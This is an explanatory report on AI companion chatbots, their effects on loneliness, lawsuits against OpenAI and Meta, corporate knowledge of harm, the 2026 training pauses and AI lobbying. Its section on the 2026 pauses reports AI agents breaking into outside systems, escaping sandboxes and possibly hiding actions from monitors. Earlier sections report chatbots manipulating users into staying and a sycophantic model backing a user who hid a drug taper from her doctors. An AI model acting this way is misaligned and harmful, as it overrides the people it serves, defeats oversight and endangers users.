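| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish. Across all 1,200 farewells, the rate is 31%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, pressed for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as though it could physically stop the user from leaving.

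Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its legal form. Its result shows that a companion app doesn't have to answer this way, but the audit doesn't show why the others did. Their owners may have told the chatbots to keep people talking or trained them to increase engagement. A chatbot playing a clingy character could also produce such lines by imitating fiction, especially where users create the characters.

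An experiment with 1,161 American adults tested whether manipulative farewells keep people chatting. After talking with a purpose-built AI companion for 15 minutes, each participant said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies. People who got the neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds. The widely quoted "up to 14×" increase in engagement fits only the message counts, which were close to zero after a neutral farewell.

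Curiosity explained the effect of the unfinished message, and anger explained part of the response to all the tactics, as people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In a sample of conversations where people wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it, including one person who suggested talking again later.

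These messages kept people chatting after they had decided to leave, without giving them anything they enjoyed. The harm from an extra minute of chat is small, though, and the participants had no history with the chatbot. The tactics may also hurt the company later. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that they made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. This partly supports the standard reply that customers punish bad conduct, at least when they can see it.

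### What happens over weeks of use

Chatbots can also help lonely people. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing, and rated their loneliness. According to De Freitas and colleagues' summary of the earlier research, companions can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. But relief after 15 minutes may not last, and several groups have since run longer trials.

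OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest studies. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

By the end, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so we cannot tell whether it or something else, such as the season, caused these changes. Participants who used it for longer each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. This is a correlation, since the researchers set only a minimum time for chatting. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots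 more.

The randomised comparisons were less worrying. People assigned the engaging voice used the chatbot most, for 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for those using text. After adjusting for time spent, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though this advantage faded with heavy use.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with Replika for three weeks with people who played word games instead. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect of the chatbot on their loneliness or relationships. A trial of that size could easily miss a small effect in either direction.

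*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers blocked one group's access to more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks and the other group's for a single day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group relative to the one-day group. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people in person, but its mood and broader wellbeing did not measurably improve.

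The groups still differed in loneliness two weeks after the block ended, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better.

Most of these people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and 84% gave productivity as their most frequent use. Some said that during the break they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. So a chatbot could make people a little lonelier just by being useful, without flattering them or prolonging conversations. Zhao and colleagues also found that the benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent using AI each day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that time spent using AI causes the harm. The benefit was larger for people who had held their accounts longer.

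Evidence on long-term companion users is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily involved with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for much of the link. But participants had chosen to use a companion themselves, and 63% of the original group had dropped out. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if unhappy people withdrew from friends and turned to chatbots.

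### Telling a product people like from one that harms them

Heavy use alone doesn't show harm, since people also spend hours on things that are good for them. High ratings don't show benefit either, especially when people give them straight after a conversation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) separates liking an experience from wanting more of it, which ratings and usage figures tend to mix up.

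They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of an open model every weekday for four weeks. The versions differed in how hard they tried to befriend the user. To make them, the researchers found a direction *v* in the model's internal activations that corresponded to seeking a relationship, and added it in different amounts:

*h*′ = *h* + *λv*

Here *h* is the model's original activations, *h*′ is the changed ones, and *λ* is the dose. At *λ* = −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it was unchanged, and at +1 it was warm, told users about itself and claimed to have feelings.

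In the first session, participants rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. People who had the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, and over the month this sadness grew while they felt less understood. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. They had come to like the AI less but want it more, a pattern psychologists also associate with dependence on drugs or gambling, although the effects here were far milder.

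The middle of the scale matters most commercially because moderately friendly versions were the most appealing and created the most attachment, while very friendly ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were friendlier to users, with the typical 2025 model matching a dose of 0.28. This is the trend one would expect if companies had been following users' ratings, but it doesn't prove that they were.

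OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction addresses part of this problem, because a rating after a month would reflect the decline in how much people like the product. A company that measured long-term success by return visits could make the problem worse, since people may keep returning to something they enjoy less.

Ibrahim and colleagues found another possible harm in a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants who discussed their lives with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with a neutral chatbot. They spent as much time with other people as before, but felt the chatbot understood them almost as well as other people did. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it is, users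 who like a sycophantic chatbot may not connect it with their slight disappointment in their friends.

A product harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, or with a less manipulative version. An evening with a chatbot may benefit someone who has nobody to call, but for someone else it replaces dinner with a friend. Some people will value the company for its own sake, even if their loneliness scores don't change. The farewell messages are easier to judge, because they delay people who have said they want to leave, and the app could simply say goodbye instead.

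None of these trials could rule out severe harm to a few people. A trial with a thousand participants will probably miss a harm that affects one user in 10,000, but among a billion users that harm would affect 100,000 people.

### The lawsuits

The lawsuits are about severe harm. De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving the companion apps Character.ai and Chai, but many of the recent suits concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant.

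Adam Raine was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI later that year. They allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to *From murders to suicides*, a Hindustan Times overview of the litigation. OpenAI denies responsibility and says his misuse of the product caused or contributed to any harm. By November 2025, families had filed four wrongful-death suits that described ChatGPT as a flawed product.

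In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, also sued OpenAI. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) gives their account. They say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years, until a question about Stoicism led to three months of conversations about nihilism and death. They allege that he asked about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. They also claim in their complaint that the company designed ChatGPT to maximise engagement, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026).

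Another case is closer to the problem of sycophancy and does not involve suicide. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up the schedule for stopping and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* reports that the New York Times counted at least 158 times when she expressed concern about the plan. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that the model is no longer available. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, a day or so after her death and almost ten months after it withdrew the sycophantic update. No court has ruled on the parents' allegations.

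Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the states share lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages, so the suits are not eight independent assessments of the evidence. Oregon sued on 17 November for at least $2 billion. It alleges that OpenAI "deliberately engineered ChatGPT with features designed to hook users", including humanlike speech and sycophantic answers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026), an opinionated report that quotes the complaint at length.

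On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The province and other plaintiffs say OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police when it closed her account over violent content in 2025. OpenAI says the content had not met its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. In November it argued that courts should not hold it to a psychotherapist's duty to warn of a patient's threats, Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*.

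OpenAI also asked the court to keep her ChatGPT conversations sealed. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused and ordered most of them made public. The company could black out only instructions for making weapons and one name. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the filings were due on 8 December. The order does not determine fault, but it lets outsiders read what the chatbot told a user who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

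Chat logs can show that a chatbot encouraged someone who later died, but not that the person would otherwise have lived, and they provide little evidence of why the company built the product as it did. OpenAI described the sycophancy in its April 2025 update as an unintended result of training on users' ratings. Oregon says the company engineered it deliberately. To prove that, the state will probably need internal records of how OpenAI chose its reward signals and what its staff expected them to do.

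## Do companies carry on when they know their products do harm?

Oregon's case against OpenAI depends partly on what the company knew. Knowledge also matters to the fourth claim in the 2023 passage, that companies may carry on even when the makers know their systems are self-serving or harmful. "Knowing" can mean several things here, and some are much worse than others.

This question covers four situations, and each needs different proof. A company may know of a specific harm, as DuPont did when its executives learned that a toxic chemical was in the local drinking water. It may have only warning signs, such as the testers' unease before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update. It may avoid research that could show whether its product does harm, so that it can honestly say it doesn't know. Or it may openly accept that its product could harm the public and build it anyway.

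| State of knowledge | What would prove it | What would leave doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing of a specific harm | A dated record showing that managers who could change the product had seen good evidence of the harm | One employee's opinion |
| Having warning signs | Complaints, surveys or test results that reached those managers and would have made a careful company look further | Signs that look clear only in hindsight |
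| Avoiding the research | A decision to stop or block a study because of what it might show | A study that nobody ran |
| Openly accepting a risk | Public statements that the product is dangerous, followed by more building | Standard cautions in the terms of service |

Avoidance is the hardest to prove because companies also drop studies for good scientific reasons. One useful check is whether the company was as strict about the methods of studies whose results it liked as it was about those it dropped.

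### Tobacco

Cigarette makers are the best-documented case of companies that knew of a specific harm, because lawsuits forced them to release their files. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that nicotine is addictive and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

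Some of the tobacco companies also suppressed research. In the early 1980s, scientists at Philip Morris found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine, a standard sign that a drug is addictive. The company stopped them from publishing and closed their laboratory in 1984. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), a federal racketeering case, that the companies had falsely denied the health effects of smoking from at least 1953 until at least 2000. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009.

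### Meta's research on its own users

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked thousands of internal documents, including research on Instagram and teenagers that The Wall Street Journal reported that September. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such feelings, and that most of them said Instagram had helped or made no difference.

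Those surveys recorded what girls believed Instagram did to them, which is a reason to investigate but can't establish the cause. A better test is to have people stop using the product and see whether they change, which Meta did in a 2020 study called Project Mercury. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports what lawyers for American school districts say they found in the company's files. They say that people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and that Meta then called off further work and said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result.

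According to the same filing, staff privately told Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. One employee worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies keeping what they knew about cigarettes to themselves. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed and that the lawyers rely on cherry-picked quotations. When the lawyers filed, the underlying documents were not public, and Meta opposed unsealing them.

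Meta's objection to the method is partly fair. As in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, participants knew what they had given up, and years of bad press about Facebook may have added to their expectations. But Meta could have run a better study if it had wanted to know the answer. If the lawyers' account is right, Meta had strong warning signs and chose not to look further, although one week-long study is weaker evidence than the decades of evidence the tobacco companies had.

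The filing alleges more directly that Meta knew optimising its products for teenage engagement led it to show teenagers more harmful content, and did it anyway. The lawyers also say Meta blocked tests of safety features that might have hurt growth. Meta disputes these allegations.

### What the 2026 trials decided

Several cases over addictive design reached court in 2026, with these results:

| Case | Result | Finding against the company |
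|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one young woman (March) | $6 million from Meta and YouTube | Negligent design and failure to warn |
| New Mexico, jury (March) | $375 million from Meta | Misled consumers about safety |
| New Mexico, judge (August) | $567 million from Meta | Created a public nuisance |
| Tennessee (August) | Settlement with Meta | None |
| Federal trial brought by states (August) | Settlements of up to $18 billion with Meta | None |
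| Los Angeles, two teenagers (by November) | Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled | None |

The Los Angeles verdict in March reveals the most about what the companies knew. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as Kaley, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the jury found both companies knew their design was dangerous. The evidence included documents showing that Meta had allowed filters that alter a user's appearance despite concerns from employees and 18 experts. KIOS's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) describes an internal memo showing that 11-year-olds, who were under Instagram's minimum age of 13, were four times as likely to keep coming back to the app as to competing apps.

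In California, a company can be negligent for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about, so negligence alone doesn't prove that it knew. But half of the $6 million was punitive damages, which the state allows only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety.

The companies argued that Kaley had suffered abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The jury had to decide only whether her use of the apps was a substantial factor in them, not whether it was the sole cause. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and in July Meta appealed (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

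In New Mexico, Judge Bryan Biedscheid wrote that the purpose and effect of Meta's platforms is to "optimize engagement, including in ways that are detrimental to teenagers' health and safety", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). But he refused to make Meta change its algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay because, according to Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*, such an order could infringe the company's free speech, conflict with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, and harm its competitive position. Meta said it would appeal.

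Reuters' *Meta disregarded its own research on teen harm, Tennessee tells jury* reports that Tennessee's lawyers showed the jury a 2017 document in which Meta product managers wrote that notifications and infinite scroll "are inherently at odds with well-being" and that the company needed to warn the public. Meta's lawyer replied that such documents prove the company looks for problems so it can fix them. This is a reasonable point about the document, though the state says Meta never gave that warning. If a company's own research becomes the best evidence against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to do less research.

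Internal documents were central to the Tennessee case, according to Hall's *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (2026), but the case ended in a settlement. The federal trial also ended in a settlement, a day after the head of Instagram testified and before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had taken the stand. AFP's *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) notes that settling spares executives from testifying and keeps internal documents from becoming public. Meta denied wrongdoing. Settlements may change how a company behaves, but they don't establish what it knew.

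### Meta's chatbot rules

The documents about Meta's AI products come closer to showing an explicit decision. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that an internal Meta rulebook allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Reuters said that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rulebook. Meta confirmed that the rulebook was genuine but said the passages allowing this were mistaken and contradicted its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

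With most chatbots, outsiders have to guess whether the company intended harmful replies. De Freitas and colleagues, for example, could not tell why companion apps pleaded with users to stay. At Meta, staff had written rules that permitted harmful replies to children, so the people who approved the rules either knew what a chatbot might say to a child or had not read them properly. The rulebook does not show that they knew any child had been harmed. A year later, Biedscheid ordered Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with children in New Mexico.

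### OpenAI's exit agreements

The public can learn what a company knows only if someone is free to tell them. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he had expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

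Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the equity provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained such provisions. He may have signed them without reading every clause, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about the provisions. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

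These agreements make former employees' silence weaker evidence that nothing was wrong, because those who said nothing may have had no complaint or may have been protecting their savings. The agreements are not evidence that either company was hiding a particular harm. Whistleblower laws offered limited help because they mostly protect reports of illegal conduct.

### Why knowing may not lead to stopping

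The AI companies have been unusually open about some of the risks. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement, published by the Center for AI Safety, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. All three companies kept building more powerful models. Unlike the tobacco companies, which denied the danger, they have given the public a chance to object. But announcing a risk does not mean that the people who would bear it have agreed to it.

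The companies' usual reason for continuing is that a competitor would go ahead anyway. Suppose a company thinks its next model has a 5% chance of causing serious public harm, and that if it held back, there is a 90% chance that a rival would release an equally dangerous model. Stopping would lower the public's risk only from 5% to 4.5%, but the company would lose all the revenue. If its rivals make the same calculation, the result is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described.

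The 90% in this example is the company's own guess, and the company has a financial reason to guess high. The calculation also covers only the option of stopping altogether, but a company can often fix a product, add a warning or remove a feature without leaving the market. For example, competition did not force Meta to let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children.

Still, the risk of losing teenagers to less restricted apps is real enough that Meta and the states accounted for it in their settlement. Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day on its apps unless a parent agrees otherwise. The limit falls to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta's chief legal officer said that success depended on the other platforms following. About $5 billion of the payout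 also depends on the states reaching similar settlements with these rivals, CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports. In effect, the deal pays the states to get the rest of the industry to accept similar terms.

Equity gives employees a personal reason to want a launch to go ahead. Someone whose shares may soon be worth millions can easily persuade themselves that a worrying test result needs more study. Equity could also make employees cautious, since a scandal can wipe out its value, but only if investors expect the scandal to be expensive. CNA's *Meta reaches $18 billion of settlements over children's social media addiction* put the total at about three to four months of the company's profit. Meta's shares rose by 1.4% on the morning it announced the settlements, though investors may have feared something worse.

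Responsibility is also divided among many people. A researcher finds the problem, a product manager is in charge of the feature, a lawyer edits the report, and an executive sees a summary among many others. Each can believe that someone else should decide what to do. In 2017, Meta's product managers wrote in an internal document that the company needed to warn the public, but this did not oblige anyone to issue the warning. AI divides responsibility further, because often one company trains a model and another builds a companion app with it.

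Executives may also sincerely doubt what their researchers tell them. Zuckerberg asked the Los Angeles jury why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. In the chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more, which suggests that people may keep using a product even as they enjoy it less.

### The pauses of 2026

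Despite these pressures, AI companies held back several times in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra*.

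In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, and OpenAI says it made repairs before resuming training.

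Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

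Public embarrassment may have prompted OpenAI's August pause, which came a month after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It is a weaker explanation for the September pause, because OpenAI stopped training about five days before it published its account of the incident. It is weakest for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem before the public had used the model, though by then the company was under close scrutiny for what its other agents had done.

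The objection that the companies acted out of self-interest is harder to answer. An agent that exceeds its authority could damage its customer's business or break into a stranger's network, and its maker could be sued for either. OpenAI therefore had good commercial reasons to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back. The public still benefits when a company avoids a danger for selfish reasons, but we can't infer that the company would be as careful when the harm is profitable. None of the 2026 pauses involved a problem like a chatbot that keeps subscribers talking while making them slightly lonelier. That would be a much harder test, because the company would lose money by fixing the problem and might be the only one to know about it.

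Outsiders also have limited ways to check whether a pause achieved its purpose. In October, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

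### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

A safety promise is meant to bind a company even when keeping it would hurt the business. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had added a similar exception to its own safety framework in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

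A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and the public could face greater danger. Withdrawing a promise openly is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it later. But competition was the foreseeable reason a company would want to escape such a promise, so a pledge that gives way to competition offers little protection when people most need it. Anthropic also made the change without needing any outside body's agreement.

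Anthropic's pause in August shows that it was still willing to stop some work after dropping the pledge. The pause covered particular training environments for a few weeks, and Anthropic decided when it began and ended. Under the old policy, a critic who wanted a wider halt could have pointed to inadequate safeguards. Now the critic would also have to show that Anthropic was well ahead of its rivals, which is difficult without access to their unreleased models.

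## How do AI companies shape the laws that bind them?

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to pause because it had made the pledge itself. A company can't cancel a law, but it can try to influence what the law says, whether it passes and how strictly officials enforce it. The second claim in the 2023 passage is that companies use this influence to weaken the rules that restrict them.

Some industry influence is useful, because legislators who never talked to anyone who builds AI systems would probably write bad rules for them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call a bad policy regulatory capture only if industry influence helped bring it about, and they don't count a good law even if every company asked for it. This definition is sensible but hard to apply, because people disagree about what the public interest requires. The experts whom Wei and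 colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

### How influence reaches lawmakers

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, most of them American. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed the interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

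| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would help China win an AI race |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university labs |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Treating company engineers as the only real experts |
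| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsoring articles and events |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Supporting friendly candidates |

The counts show what these observers had noticed. They don't measure how often each channel changes a law. The sample was small and not random. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

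Direct lobbying is a form of advocacy. One interviewee said that elected officials practically have to meet lobbyists, because refusing looks like a snub. Six large technology companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. That is about three for every five members of Congress. Civil-society groups also lobby on AI, but their budgets are typically in the low six figures, according to Truthout.

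When companies influence lawmakers through expert advice, lobbying is harder to distinguish from honest help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, and in AI these are often the dominant companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue over technical details, where they have data that legislators lack. Lobbyists also help to draft legislative proposals, and an interviewee from a European think tank thought the period before a draft exists might matter most, because that is when the shape of the law is decided.

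Companies can influence research without asking anyone to change their mind. Academics who study large models often need a company's computing power, so they may choose questions that interest the company. A company can also fund people who already agree with it, so that legislators hear more from its side even though nobody has lied.

People also move between government and industry. A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, went to work for Microsoft, which was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Richard Burr, who once chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, works at DLA Piper, a law firm whose lobbying clients include OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government. Such people bring knowledge as well as contacts, but the contacts seem to be worth a lot. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that when a senator left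 office, the revenue of lobbyists who had worked on that senator's staff fell by 24%.

Finally, a company can threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but he took this back within days. In December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that some services might withdraw from American states where compliance was too difficult, as Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Such warnings may be accurate, since complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small companies. Officials often can't tell an accurate warning from a bluff, and the threat is more persuasive when a government depends on the company's systems.

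### What the companies spend

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their spending every quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Infobae gives the figures from the filings of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) gives those for the previous quarter.

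| Company | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | $1.53 million |
| Last three combined | $4.42 million | $5.79 million |

The AI developers started from a low base. Anthropic spent only $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, Fortune reports.

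*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a higher total of about $7.5 million for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, because Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying law. The different definitions make it hard to compare Nvidia with the others, but they don't explain why POGO reached a larger sum from the same federal disclosures.

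More likely, POGO added the fees that outside lobbying firms reported receiving from the three companies to the amounts in the companies' own filings. POGO says the total rose by 22% from the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. That is $1.7 million more than the total in the companies' own filings, the same gap as in the third quarter, and steady fees to outside firms would produce this pattern. If this inference is right, POGO may have counted some money twice, because a company's own filing is supposed to include what it pays outside firms.

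The totals leave out lobbying in state capitals, most advertising and research grants. They also exclude election spending, toward which AI companies, executives and investors have given over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

In their lobbying filings, Anthropic listed child safety, export controls and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that now fall on households, while OpenAI listed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that these disclosures show which subjects a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not whether it supported or opposed a bill or got its way.

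### Why companies don't spend more

OpenAI's third-quarter spending comes to $6.12 million over a full year. In August 2026 The Business Times put the company's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, and in late September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Lobbying therefore costs OpenAI

$6.12 million ÷ $70 billion ≈ 0.009% to $6.12 million ÷ $40 billion ≈ 0.015%

of its revenue, or between 9 and 15 cents for every $1,000. If political influence is so valuable, this looks absurdly small. The economist Gordon Tullock raised the same puzzle about American politics in 1972.

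Lobbying usually changes very little. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money did not reliably win. On most issues policy did not change at all, and wealthy groups often faced opposition from other wealthy groups. Spending more also brings diminishing returns, because officials have limited time for meetings.

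Lobbying can still be extremely profitable. Karam Kang (2016) found that spending on lobbying over energy legislation had only a very small effect on whether a policy became law, but earned an average return of more than 130% because so much money was at stake. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) estimated that companies lobbying for a 2004 tax break on profits that American multinationals brought home gained over $220 for each dollar spent. They chose a case in which the lobbyists won, so their figure doesn't show what a typical campaign earns.

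Both findings can hold, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a proposed law would cost OpenAI $1 billion, and a year of lobbying makes the law one percentage point less likely to pass. That reduction is worth 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, to the company, which is more than the $6.12 million it spends on lobbying. Lobbying is then profitable even though it would change the outcome only once in a hundred times.

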